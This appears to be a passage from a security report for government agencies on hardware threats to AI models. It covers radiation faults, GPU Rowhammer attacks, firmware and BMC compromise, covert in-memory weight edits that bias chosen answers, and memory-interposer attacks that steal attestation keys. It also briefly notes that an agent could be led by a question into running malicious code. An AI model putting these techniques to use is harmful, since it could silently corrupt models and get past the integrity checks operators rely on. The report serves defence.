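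A proton test of a smaller system shows how a silent error can persist. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) tested an image classifier on a reprogrammable chip, with a total dose of about 18,000 rads measured in water. The workload stopped seven times. Two stops required a program restart, four a reboot or reset, and one a full power cycle.

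In two further cases the system kept running but gave wrong answers. In one, it classified 61 images correctly and then labelled the next 39 "bird", although none of the test images showed a bird. The answers arrived at the normal speed, and the system log, memory test and power readings all looked normal. The errors stopped only because the researchers had scheduled a reload of the chip's configuration after every 100 images.

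All nine events occurred when the beam covered the memory and other parts of the board as well as the main chip, rather than the main chip alone. The memory had no error correction and is an obvious possible cause. Memon and colleagues do not attribute the events to it, because they ran the wide-beam tests last, when the board had already absorbed a considerable dose. They recommend checking the accelerator's answers directly. For instance, a satellite could classify a known image every few minutes and reload the accelerator if the answer is wrong.

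Radiation also reaches aircraft and, to a lesser extent, the ground, mostly as neutrons. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* tested a small network that recognises handwritten digits at Britain's ChipIR facility, which reproduces this neutron radiation. The network's accuracy stayed at about 82% in runs of about 20 minutes, but dropped suddenly in two of six four-hour runs. The paper suggests that the drops may have come from faults missing from its simulations, which covered only the memory holding the network's connections.

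Storage drives can be more vulnerable to radiation than the accelerator. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes a 2022 test in which The Aerospace Corporation exposed four commercial storage drives to protons for about eight hours. The two Western Digital drives stopped working a tenth as often as those from two other makers, and one of the others failed permanently. The Western Digital drives should stop about once every two years in a low orbit of around 500 kilometres. To restart a stopped drive, the satellite must switch the host computer off and on again without anyone on board.

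## Memory attacks on graphics processors

An attacker who knows which bits of a model matter most still has to flip them in a running machine. With Rowhammer, the attacker can do this by running an ordinary program. Researchers first used it against a separate graphics card in 2025. NVIDIA responded by recommending measures that stopped their attack, but a new attack bypassed those measures in August 2026.

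### Why reading one row can damage another

A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. To read one value, the chip has to open the whole row that holds it, which makes cells in the neighbouring rows lose a little charge. Opening a row once does no harm, but if a program opens it often enough, a weak cell in a neighbouring row loses so much charge that the chip reads the wrong bit.

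All cells slowly leak charge even without an attack, so the chip regularly restores the charge in every row, which is called refreshing. GDDR6, the memory on the cards in these attacks, refreshes each row at least every 32 milliseconds. An attacker has to open a row enough times to cause a flip before the next refresh. This has become easier as manufacturers have packed cells closer together. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the number of openings needed fell from 139,000 in DDR3, an older kind of computer memory, to 10,000 in its successor, DDR4.

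Manufacturers therefore added a defence called target row refresh. The chip looks for rows that a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers also open many decoy rows to hide the ones that do the damage. Opening decoys leaves less time for the attack itself.

Attackers also cannot choose which cells flip. Each chip has its own weak cells, and an attacker has to find them and then get the victim's data stored there. A chip with thousands of weak cells gives an attacker far more options than a chip with eight.

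### GPUHammer and the advice to turn on ECC

Graphics cards seemed difficult to attack for two reasons. Their memory takes about four times as long to respond as a CPU's, so an attacker can open a row of memory fewer times between refreshes, and NVIDIA does not publish which addresses share a block of memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar made up for the slow responses by using the GPU's parallel design to run many memory accesses at once.

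Researchers tested an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory that cloud companies also rent out. They found eight bit flips in four memory banks (separate blocks of rows), which hold about 1% of the card's memory. In five image-recognition models, one such flip in the top exponent bit of a single weight cut accuracy by 56 to 80%, because changing that bit can make a small number enormous.

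The attack worked only if the attacker and the victim shared a graphics card and ECC was off. In July 2025 NVIDIA advised customers to turn ECC on, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. This was good advice at the time because ECC can correct single-bit flips, and the researchers had seen no other kind, according to their GPUHammer website.

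Not everyone followed the advice to turn on ECC, which can slow a card with GDDR memory by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of its memory. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found two cloud providers renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

### From damaged data to control of the host

Three attacks from 2026, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, went further and targeted the GPU's page tables. A page table translates the memory addresses a program uses into physical locations. It also keeps programs apart, because a program cannot reach a location that its table does not list. NVIDIA's GPUs store these tables in the card's own memory, where Rowhammer can corrupt them.

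A flip that changes one entry in the attacker's own page table makes that entry point to a different location. With careful preparation, the attacker can make it point to another part of the page table. The attacker's program can then rewrite the table to give itself access to everything on the card. In *GeForge*, Wan needed only one flip to do this.

In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues used this access to steal secret keys from an NVIDIA library for quantum-resistant encryption and to copy a language model's weights. They also changed one branch in the code of a mathematics library, which cut models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. This second attack does not change the weights, so an operator could not detect it by comparing them with a trusted copy.

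A page-table entry records whether a location is on the card or in the host computer's memory. An attacker who can edit the entry can direct the GPU to the host's memory, which contains the operating system. The standard protection is the IOMMU, a unit in the host that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can access.

Enabling the IOMMU would stop GDDRHammer and GeForge from taking over the host, but Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that computers' default start-up settings leave it off. GeForge can reach the host only when the IOMMU is disabled, though Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* misleadingly says that it works "even when" the IOMMU is disabled.

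GPUBreach takes over the host even with the IOMMU on. A GPU has to exchange data with its driver, the software that controls it from the host, so the IOMMU must let the GPU write to some of the driver's memory. GPUBreach corrupts data there that the driver trusts. The driver has full rights over the host, and the corrupted data makes it write to places the attacker could not reach directly. The takeover takes less than 20 seconds on an A6000, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*. A driver that checked this data more carefully could block the takeover, but the bit flips would still occur.

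Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compare the flip rates of the four early attacks on the same model of card with ECC off:

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000 | Most serious result | Would the IOMMU protect the host? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined image models | It did not attack the host |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host | Yes |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host | No |
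| GDDRHammer | 758 | Access to all the host's memory | Yes |

GDDRHammer's result is nearly as serious as the other two. heise online's *GPUBreach* reports that GDDRHammer did not give the attacker an administrator's command line, but a program that can rewrite all the host's memory should be able to get one. The researchers said it could, according to Schneier on Security.

The damage an attack did depended little on the number of bit flips. GeForge took over a computer with barely more flips per gigabyte than GPUHammer needed to spoil a model. ECC would have protected against all four attacks, though, because the flips were too sparse for several to land in the same protected block.

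### GPUThor and the limits of ECC

GPUThor, an attack that researchers at the University of Toronto published in August 2026, produces far more bit flips than earlier attacks. Those attacks opened decoy rows about as often as the rows that did the damage. GPUThor opens the damaging rows much more often and times its decoys around the moments when the chip's defence acts, which are rarer than earlier researchers had assumed. According to CyberInsider (2026), it opens each damaging row about 110,000 times before the next refresh, 6.6 times as many as in earlier attacks.

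Lin and colleagues tested four memory banks on each of four workstation cards with error-correcting code (ECC) turned off. In the table, a double or triple flip means two or three bit flips within the same 16 bytes, the amount of data each code protects on these cards.

| Card | Flips per gigabyte | Double flips found | Triple flips found | Also tested with ECC on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 | No |
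| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 | No |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 | No |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 | Yes |

The paper reports up to 23,500 times as many flips as GPUHammer, but that figure compares its results on an A5000 with GPUHammer's on an A6000. On the A6000 alone, the increase is about 7,000-fold. This brings GPUs close to the 550,000 flips per gigabyte that researchers have caused in ordinary computer memory.

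ECC on these cards detects two bit flips in a block but can treat three as one and change the wrong bit while trying to correct the error. Across the four cards, the researchers found 387 double flips and two triple flips, most of them on the A5000.

The researchers could test the attack with ECC enabled only on the A6000, which they owned, because the cloud provider hosting the other three cards did not let customers turn ECC on. In four banks of the A6000, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, or about one per hour of hammering. Each error stopped every program on the card and forced a reset. If each reset took 18 minutes, a continuous attack would keep the card out of service for about 5.5 hours a day.

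They also caused one triple flip that ECC miscorrected without stopping anything. The same card had shown no triple flips when the researchers tested four banks with ECC off, so finding none in a few banks is little evidence that the rest of a card is free of them. If all the A6000's banks were like these four, it would have roughly a hundred such spots, but a single case is a weak basis for that estimate.

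Lin and colleagues used both triple and double flips to take over the host. After the triple flip, the GPU kept running normally, and the attack succeeded even with the IOMMU on. After a double flip, the GPU reports an error but takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the attacker's program, and the final steps of the takeover need less than one millisecond. The double-flip attack is easier, but it works only with the IOMMU off.

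ECC also makes the attack much slower. The whole takeover of an A6000 takes about a minute with ECC off. With it on, the attacker first spends about four days finding suitable memory cells, then less than two minutes on the attack itself. An alert administrator could notice the search during those four days.

Some press accounts are bleaker than the paper. The paper shows a host takeover with ECC on only for the A6000, and its 387 double flips came from tests with ECC off. But The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports both the flips and takeovers from all four cards as happening with ECC on. The other three cards may well be vulnerable with ECC on too, particularly the A5000, which the researchers estimate would have an uncorrectable error every 20 minutes. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) understates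 the rate of forced resets on the A6000, giving one every two hours, half the rate in the paper.

### What the attacker needs

All five attacks require running a program on the GPU, which someone who can only send questions to a language model cannot do. But the program needs no special rights, and a user could start it for the attacker by installing a doctored software package or, as the University of Toronto researchers warn, by opening a downloaded game or AI model.

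To damage or steal another user's data directly, the attacker must also share the card with that user. Programs from different users may take turns on a card while their data stays in memory, or they may run side by side. NVIDIA's server cards can also be divided into separate partitions, an arrangement GPUBreach did not study. Taking over the host requires no sharing, so a card with a single user is still at risk from that user's software.

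Whether the attacks succeed also depends on the card model. GDDRHammer tested 25 cards with GDDR6, and Tom's Hardware reports that most were vulnerable. GeForge caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card. Consumer cards without ECC have no protection against GPUBreach, according to BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*. But GPUThor caused no flips on several other GDDR6 cards, including the A10, from the same generation as the four vulnerable cards, and the newer L4 and L40.

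### Server cards with HBM

The largest AI models run mostly on server cards with HBM, and the evidence for these cards is more reassuring. GPUHammer found no bit flips on an A100. In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues said they knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack on server GPUs with HBM. GPUThor later caused no flips on an A30, a smaller server card with HBM2.

These results do not show that HBM is immune. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar cite laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 chips, on special test equipment, began to flip after about 20,000 row openings. GPUThor makes several times that many openings on the cards where it works, so the server cards may have better defences, or the attack may not suit them. *GPU Memory Exploits*, by the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams, suggests another explanation for the A100 and H100, which is that error correction inside the memory chips probably hides single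 flips. If so, an attack that caused several flips at once might still succeed.

According to The Next Web, the GPUThor paper warns that an attacker could take over the host through an A100. The A100 relies on the same class of error-correcting code, so a triple bit flip could get past it, but the researchers have not caused one on that card. The A100 and later server cards can also confine a detected error to the program that triggered it, which should make it harder to crash other users' jobs.

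An agency that uses only HBM cards is therefore at less risk from the known attacks, but one newly published attack could change that. GPU owners had relied on ECC for only about a year when GPUThor bypassed it.

### How NVIDIA and the cloud companies responded

NVIDIA learned of GPUThor in April 2026 and published new guidance in August. OSG (2026), a network through which research institutions share computing power, passed the guidance on to its members. NVIDIA still recommends turning ECC on, but no longer considers it enough. The company also recommends checking that the IOMMU is working, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, reviewing who shares each card, and using data-centre products where security matters most.

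Using ECC and the IOMMU together is much better advice than using ECC alone, because each covers a gap in the other. ECC forces the attacker to spend days preparing, and the IOMMU blocks takeovers that use double flips. However, the triple-flip attack worked with both in place. NVIDIA describes a properly configured IOMMU as able to "block or substantially limit" the takeover, but it is safer to rely on it only to limit the takeover substantially.

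Error counts can give early warning of an attack, but ordinary faults also cause many corrected errors on cards with ECC. Administrators should therefore check which programs were running when the errors began. Lin and colleagues add that the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so staff need to check it often.

A driver update cannot fully solve the problem. Lasting protection would require memory chips that count how often a program opens each row, so that decoys no longer help the attacker, or codes that can correct several flips in a block. Both take up space or time, and nobody can add them to a card after it leaves the factory.

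The researchers also informed Google, Microsoft and Amazon about the attacks. Google paid the GPUBreach team a $600 reward. heise online compares this with rewards of up to $43,000 for flaws in Google's Chrome browser and concludes that Google does not consider GPUBreach very dangerous. That is a reasonable reading of how Google sees its own risk, but the reward is weaker evidence about the risk to others, because a company that mostly rents out HBM cards would have little exposure to an attack on workstation cards. Google also awarded the $600 before GPUThor appeared.

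The US Air Force's research office supported GDDRHammer, and Canada's signals-intelligence agency helped to fund GPUThor. This funding does not mean that either government has seen such an attack in use. When NVIDIA first recommended ECC in 2025, TechSpot reported that nobody was actively exploiting the flaw. The GPUThor team planned to release its code on 15 November 2026, which would make it easier for others to try the attack and for agencies to test their own cards.

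### Which government machines share cards

Sharing is easiest to see in research computing. OSG's members let scientists from many institutions run their own programs on pooled machines. OSG told its members to prioritize shared systems, GDDR6 cards and machines where users can run any GPU program. Its pool has included A10 cards, on which GPUThor found no bit flips, and older RTX 2080 Ti cards.

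Agencies do not publish how they divide up the cards in classified systems. The risk depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Who can run programs on the card | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Research cluster open to many institutions | Scientists who may not know one another | One user reads or damages another's data, or takes over the server |
| Cloud card shared between customers | Other customers | The same, and the agency may be unable to turn ECC on |
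| Secure cluster shared by several projects | Cleared staff from each project | An insider reads data from a project they have no right to see |
| Workstation with one user | The user, and the makers of any software installed | Malicious software takes over the whole computer |
| Server that runs one approved model | Administrators only | Small, unless an attacker first gets in another way |

The secure cluster is still at risk even if all its users have security clearances. Intelligence agencies often restrict information to the cleared staff who need it for their work. On a shared card, that separation depends partly on the page tables that these attacks corrupt. Giving each project its own cards would protect the data in each card's memory, but an attacker who took over the host could still reach the other cards in the same server. Giving each project its own servers would be safer, but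 would leave more of the expensive hardware idle.

For a server that runs one approved model, the priority is to control what gets installed. An agency could accept software only from a vetted internal source and prevent the model from writing and running GPU code. The second restriction matters because many AI agents can write and run programs, and an outsider could gain the access these attacks require by asking such an agent a question that leads it to run a malicious program.

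An insider could also use Rowhammer to use up an isolated site's supply of graphics cards. After more than eight uncorrectable errors in one memory bank, the A6000 runs out of spare rows there and is flagged as eligible for replacement. In tests with ECC on, Rowhammer reached that point within 18 hours. A site that keeps one spare card and waits weeks for the next delivery could lose both the card in use and the spare in a weekend, and in the logs the errors would look like a run of bad memory.

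## Attacks through firmware and server management controllers

Rowhammer lets an ordinary program flip bits only in memory cells that happen to be weak. An attacker who controls a server's firmware or its baseboard management controller (BMC) can often write any value to the server's memory, though gaining that control is difficult.

### How a server starts

A server starts in stages, and each stage is supposed to check the next one's digital signature before running it. The maker signs its software with a private key, and the earlier stage uses the matching public key to reject anything the maker did not sign.

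| Stage | What it does | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | Runs the first code, which is fixed in a chip | Nothing |
| Motherboard firmware | Prepares the memory and devices and finds the operating system | Root of trust |
| Operating system | Runs programs and controls their access to memory | Motherboard firmware, if a setting called Secure Boot is on |
| GPU driver | Controls the graphics processor | Operating system |
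| Model | Answers questions | The software that loads it, if the publisher signed the file |

No startup stage can reliably check the ones before it, because it relies on them for all its information about the machine. Malicious motherboard firmware can skip the signature check and start an altered operating system. That system can then load a genuine driver and model, and the later checks will appear to pass. The GPU has its own firmware and root of trust, but these don't help much if the host sends an uncompromised GPU the wrong numbers.

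Malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing every disk, because the motherboard firmware is stored in a separate memory chip on the circuit board, and the baseboard management controller's (BMC's) firmware is usually in another. Installing clean firmware may also fail, because the existing firmware often carries out the update, and a malicious version can skip it and report success. The surest remedy is to rewrite the chip with external equipment or replace the board.

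### NVIDIA's study of management controllers

A BMC gives administrators a remote screen, keyboard and mouse, so whoever controls it has much the same power as someone sitting at the server. NVIDIA's offensive security team tested a BMC firmware package that many data-centre servers use. The team worked from a copy of the firmware without its source code, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits. How far the researchers got depended on the access they started with:

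| Starting point | What the team could do |
|---|---|
| Network access to the BMC, but no password | Identify valid usernames and guess weak passwords offline, or run its own code on the BMC through a separate flaw |
| A BMC password | Obtain every user's password, read sensitive files and alter the BMC's memory |
| Full control of the BMC | Take over the host's operating system without a password for it |

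The first row is the most worrying because anyone who could reach the login service could attack it. One of the weaknesses in that service had been public since 2013. The firmware also lacked the standard protections that modern operating systems have against memory errors, which made the exploits easier to write.

Secure Boot was off on the test server, but enabling it might not have helped, because the BMC could write directly to the chip that stores the motherboard's settings. The team confirmed that these writes could turn Secure Boot off. A password on the settings menu blocks an easier way to turn it off, but probably doesn't block direct writes to the chip.

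American Megatrends (AMI), which makes the firmware, patched the flaws and coordinated fixes with its customers. NVIDIA issued its own vulnerability notices so that owners of its systems could act sooner. But a patch protects a server only after the owner installs it, and owners may be slow to update a component they rarely think about. The team gained control of the host but did not go on to alter an AI model.

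### Attacks outside the laboratory

Attackers have used firmware in real intrusions. In 2018 the security company ESET found LoJax, malicious motherboard firmware that could survive reinstalling the operating system and replacing the hard disk. ESET attributed it to Sednit, a group that the US government links to Russian military intelligence. In 2021 the Iranian company Amnpardaz reported iLOBleed, which infected the management controllers of Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers and repeatedly wiped the servers' disks. It also blocked administrators' attempts to update the firmware and showed them a false version number.

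The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added a flaw in AMI's BMC firmware to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in June 2025. The flaw let an attacker bypass the login. CISA did not publish who had used it or against whom, so the listing is good evidence that attackers use this route but little evidence of how often.

The public accounts of these cases describe spying, destruction or unauthorised access, and none describes a change to an AI model. An intruder who controls a server can steal its files or shut it down, which is simpler than altering a model and may be more useful to the intruder. Altering a model makes sense mainly for an opponent who wants the victim to keep trusting that model.

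### What a signed model file proves

Model signing extends the start-up checks to the model. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes a standard the company has used since March 2025 for the models it publishes in its online catalogue. For each file, the publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. It then signs the complete list of hashes, so one signature covers the weights, the settings and the tokenizer. A customer recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with NVIDIA's public certificate.

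A successful check shows the customer that the files in storage are the ones NVIDIA signed. But the model runs from a copy in memory. If someone later alters that copy, the files in storage don't change, so checking them again will still succeed.

The weights cannot stay encrypted throughout the calculation because, as Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains, the operations need direct access to the values of the inputs and weights. Some processors can encrypt their memory, but they still have to decrypt each weight to use it, and software running inside the protected area can change that weight.

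A publisher's signature also does not cover anything the customer adds, such as an agency's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each question). An attacker could alter many answers by changing one sentence of the prompt, and might find that easier than editing billions of weights.

### The Eclypsium demonstration

On 29 October 2026, the firmware security company Eclypsium published a demonstration of this problem on an NVIDIA computing platform. Lyngaas (2026) first reported the research for CNN in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. Eclypsium calls the difference between the file that passed its checks and the model in memory an "integrity gap", according to International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026).

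何 (2026), reporting from Taiwan in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, describes how researchers remotely altered a model's weights. The altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The attack took less than a minute, and users saw no sign of it.

That minute probably excludes the time needed to break in. According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), the attacker must already have access to the BMC or to a data processing unit (DPU), and certain protective settings must be off. A DPU is a network card with its own processor that handles traffic for the host. From the DPU, an attacker could read and change code and data in the server's memory.

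Writing for Eclypsium in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, Garland (2026) says that traditional security controls did not detect the compromise. This is plausible because most security software runs on the host and monitors its files and programs, while a DPU can write directly to memory without starting a program on the host or changing a file.

Several of the most alarming claims go beyond the demonstration:

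| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Altering a running model's weights can change chosen answers | Shown on an NVIDIA platform |
| Conventional monitoring can miss the change | Reported by Eclypsium from the same work |
| The method would work on other makers' hardware | Argued |
| A small change could make a model write insecure software | Argued |
| China, Russia or the United States could target particular users this way | Argued |

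The claim about insecure software comes from a passage about what a change "could" do, quoted in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026). Eclypsium had already argued in *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware* that a backdoor in the BMC of an NVIDIA DGX server could control the models on it. The new work makes that argument more credible but still assumes the access that such a backdoor would provide.

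Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the result. Its *AI Infrastructure* advertises a product that checks GPUs, servers and management controllers, and the company joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups in December 2025 (Eclypsium, 2025). It also markets to the Pentagon. Its *Technical Blueprint Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* cites Executive Order 14409, which is mainly about software, as one of the mandates its product helps to satisfy.

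Kalaycı reports that two independent hardware security specialists reviewed the findings for CNN and found them credible, and that Eclypsium briefed the NSA and CISA. A review is weaker evidence than it would be if a separate team repeated the attack.

According to 何, NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. That reply is consistent with the demonstration, which worked only with protective settings off. The disagreement is about how often they are off in practice. Secure Boot was off on the server in NVIDIA's own BMC study, and the Rowhammer researchers found cloud companies renting out cards without error correction. An agency would therefore be unwise to assume that its servers have the right settings.

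Kalaycı also mentions an incorrect, AI-assisted US intelligence report that could have led the US Navy to stop a Chinese ship in spring 2026. Kalaycı does not attribute the error to tampering, but the case suggests that a model's wrong answer could come close to causing a military confrontation before anyone corrects it.

### A simpler way to change a running model

An attacker may not need firmware. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) describes a laboratory test in which a malicious Python module (add-on software) rewrote a model's weights in GPU memory. Stojaczyk and Tinoco report that security tools focused on the CPU miss such attacks. Their employer, Stealthium, sells a tool that detects them, so this is evidence from a second vendor rather than independent confirmation.

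The test used rank-one model editing, a technique that researchers developed to change individual facts in a language model. Part of the model multiplies an input x by a table of weights W. The edit adds a second table, made from two lists of numbers, u and v:

new output = Wx + u(v · x)

The term v · x measures how closely the input matches v. It is near zero for most questions, so the output hardly changes, but it is large for questions on the chosen subject, and the edit then pushes the answer in the direction of u. An altered model could therefore do well on a general test and still give false answers about one country's missiles.

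Geller also reports Eclypsium's view that the host computer, with its operating system and drivers, is the easiest target. An attacker who can already run software there would attack the firmware mainly to keep access after the operating system is reinstalled and to avoid security tools.

### How well the defences work

Measured start-up records what a server loaded. Before each stage runs, the previous one computes its hash and sends it to a security chip, which combines it with the value it already holds:

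new value = hash(old value, hash of the next stage)

Software that runs later can add to this record but can't restore an earlier value without a restart, so a malicious boot stage can't erase its own trace. Attestation sends the signed record to a remote party for checking. NVIDIA's service covers the CPU and GPU together, and the customer can withhold the key that decrypts the model until the check succeeds. Attestation is a strong defence against altered firmware if the root of trust is sound and nobody has physically tampered with the machine. But it typically happens only once, at start-up, and even hourly checks would mostly confirm what the server loaded, not what its memory now contains.

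Running the model in a trusted execution environment gives more protection after start-up. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* does not cover vulnerable software inside the protected area, so a malicious module that the agency itself installed there could still rewrite the weights.

A separate management network is probably the best value of these measures. It keeps the BMCs out of reach of office computers and the internet, which blocks attacks that need only a network connection. NVIDIA recommends it along with prompt patching and monitoring of BMC logins and firmware changes, and the NSA and CISA gave similar advice in 2023. A separate network offers less protection against an intruder with a stolen administrator password. An intruder who already controls the host may also be able to reach the BMC through their connection inside the server.

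Firmware inventories list the version and hash of the firmware in every component, which helps staff find servers that still need a patch. Compiling one is a large job, since Eclypsium counts dozens of components and thousands of program files in each server. Inventories matter most when a cloud company moves a server from one customer to another. But malware like iLOBleed can falsify the version number that firmware reports, so the hashes should come from a root of trust or from equipment that reads the chip directly.

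Checking weights in memory addresses the integrity gap most directly. One model in NVIDIA's catalogue takes up 131 gigabytes, which a Rubin GPU could read in about six milliseconds at its peak memory speed of 22 terabytes a second. Reading the weights once a minute would use about 0.01% of the GPU's memory bandwidth, though computing the hashes would take longer than reading the weights. Software may also rearrange or compress the weights as it loads them, in which case the reference hash has to come from a clean copy already in memory.

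Deciding what should run the check is harder, because a compromised host could send back the correct hash from an earlier check. Including a new random number in each calculation prevents this, but an attacker who has kept a clean copy of the weights could still compute the right answer from that copy. The check also misses changes to the code around the model, such as the one in the GPUBreach attack.

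Comparing answers from two servers can reveal tampering wherever it occurred. Random sampling works poorly if the attacker has targeted a narrow subject. If the tampering changes one answer in 10,000, repeating 1,000 random questions on a clean server has about a 10% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance takes about 30,000 questions. Repeating every question that could affect a serious decision is more useful. Rounding may change an answer's wording even without tampering, so an analyst has to compare the conclusions. The second server should have separate administrators, a separate management network and preferably a different maker's firmware, so that one attack is less likely to compromise both.

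## Physical tampering, attestation and chip location checks

Attestation gives a remote customer signed evidence of what software a server loaded, but the signature depends on secret keys inside the server's chips. In 2025 researchers showed that someone who can open the server can steal those keys with cheap equipment. Their results also matter for the debate in Congress over whether exported AI chips should report their location, because those reports would come from chips that someone else physically controls.

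### How a protected computation starts

An agency that rents accelerators may want to keep its questions and its model secret from the company that runs the server. A trusted execution environment is supposed to make that possible. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how NVIDIA's version works on the H100, partly by intercepting messages between the driver and the chip, because NVIDIA has published few details. In outline, it works like this:

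1. The host processor, from Intel or AMD, starts a confidential virtual machine. This is a software computer whose memory the processor encrypts with a temporary key, so the server's own operating system cannot read it. The processor also records a hash of the software it loads.
2. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware, starts it and enters a protected mode.
3. The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive the keys that encrypt the data they exchange.
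4. The customer asks for evidence. The host processor signs a report on the virtual machine, and the GPU signs a report on itself with a key that traces back to a secret burned into the chip at the factory.
5. The customer checks both signatures against the manufacturers' certificates. If the reports list the expected software, the customer sends the key that decrypts the model.

The GPU cannot provide this protection alone. The virtual machine holds the sensitive data before the GPU receives it and can configure the GPU fully, so anyone who breaks into the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection. *C8s* (2026), which describes a system for running protected programs across many servers, therefore treats the host processor as the trust anchor for both the virtual machine and the GPU.

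The GPU's memory is also less exposed than the host's. It holds unencrypted data but sits inside the chip's package, and Gu and colleagues note that an attacker who tried to probe it would probably destroy the chip. The host's memory usually plugs into slots on the motherboard, where anyone who opens the machine can reach it.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's newer Blackwell systems extend the protection to the links between GPUs. However, *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) notes that a customer who rents some of the GPUs in such a server cannot yet get signed evidence about the program that manages those links or about how it routes data. None of these systems guarantees availability, because whoever runs the server can switch it off at any time.

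### Three attacks through the memory slot

The three attacks of 2025 all use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*) and then extended it to newer memory (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026).

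| Attack | Memory | Cost of the device | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the current generation | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, forged reports, and signing keys from a protected AMD machine |

Battering RAM actively interferes with memory by making two addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that the processor does not guard. On Intel servers, this let the researchers read and change the memory of programs protected by SGX, Intel's older kind of trusted execution environment.

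WireTap and TEE.fail observe memory traffic without altering it. They exploit the fact that the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, which *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) identifies as a root cause of TEE.fail and Battering RAM. If a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, an attacker who has seen the encrypted form of each can later recognise the answer without decrypting it.

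An attestation key leaks in much the same way. To sign a report, the processor picks a one-time secret number, k, and works through it a few bits at a time, fetching an entry from a table at each step. By matching the encrypted entries, the attacker learns k. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, and the attacker also knows z, the hash of the report, and n, a public constant. The private key d is then:

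d = (s × k − z) ÷ r (mod n)

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues needed only one signature to recover the signing key. With the key, they could sign a report for any software on any computer, and it would pass as coming from a genuine, fully updated Intel machine. They also presented a real NVIDIA report from a different computer as if it came from theirs. A customer would have seen two valid reports while the model ran without protection.

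TEE.fail requires control of the server's operating system as well as physical access to its hardware, because the attacker has to steer the right data to the memory module with the interposer. A dishonest hosting company already has both, but a cleaner or a visiting technician would need an accomplice or a stolen password. Few attackers would be deterred by the cost of the equipment. Earlier researchers had put it at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts.

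### Where "out of scope" is a sufficient answer

Intel and AMD both replied that these features were never meant to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) cited a 2021 paper in which it said that its server memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel declined to register the first two attacks as vulnerabilities, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position on the third. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plans for a fix.

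The security writer Bruce Schneier disagrees, arguing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly what this technology is supposed to withstand. The companies have the stronger case on what they wrote down, but Schneier is right about why many customers buy the technology. A customer who already trusted everyone near the server would need it much less.

For an agency, the answer depends on where the machine is. At a guarded site with cleared staff, the companies' reply is mostly sufficient, because an intruder would have to get past the guards, open a server and take control of its operating system. The main remaining danger is insiders. KU Leuven lists data-centre maintenance staff as possible attackers and warns that Battering RAM leaves no trace. The site should therefore have two people present whenever someone opens a server, and should inspect memory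 slots after repairs.

An attestation report from a server in a foreign data centre provides very little assurance. The operator controls the building, the server and the operating system, and a foreign government may be able to compel the operator to cooperate. A valid report still gives some protection against other customers and careless administrators, but an agency should not rely on it to hide anything from the host government.

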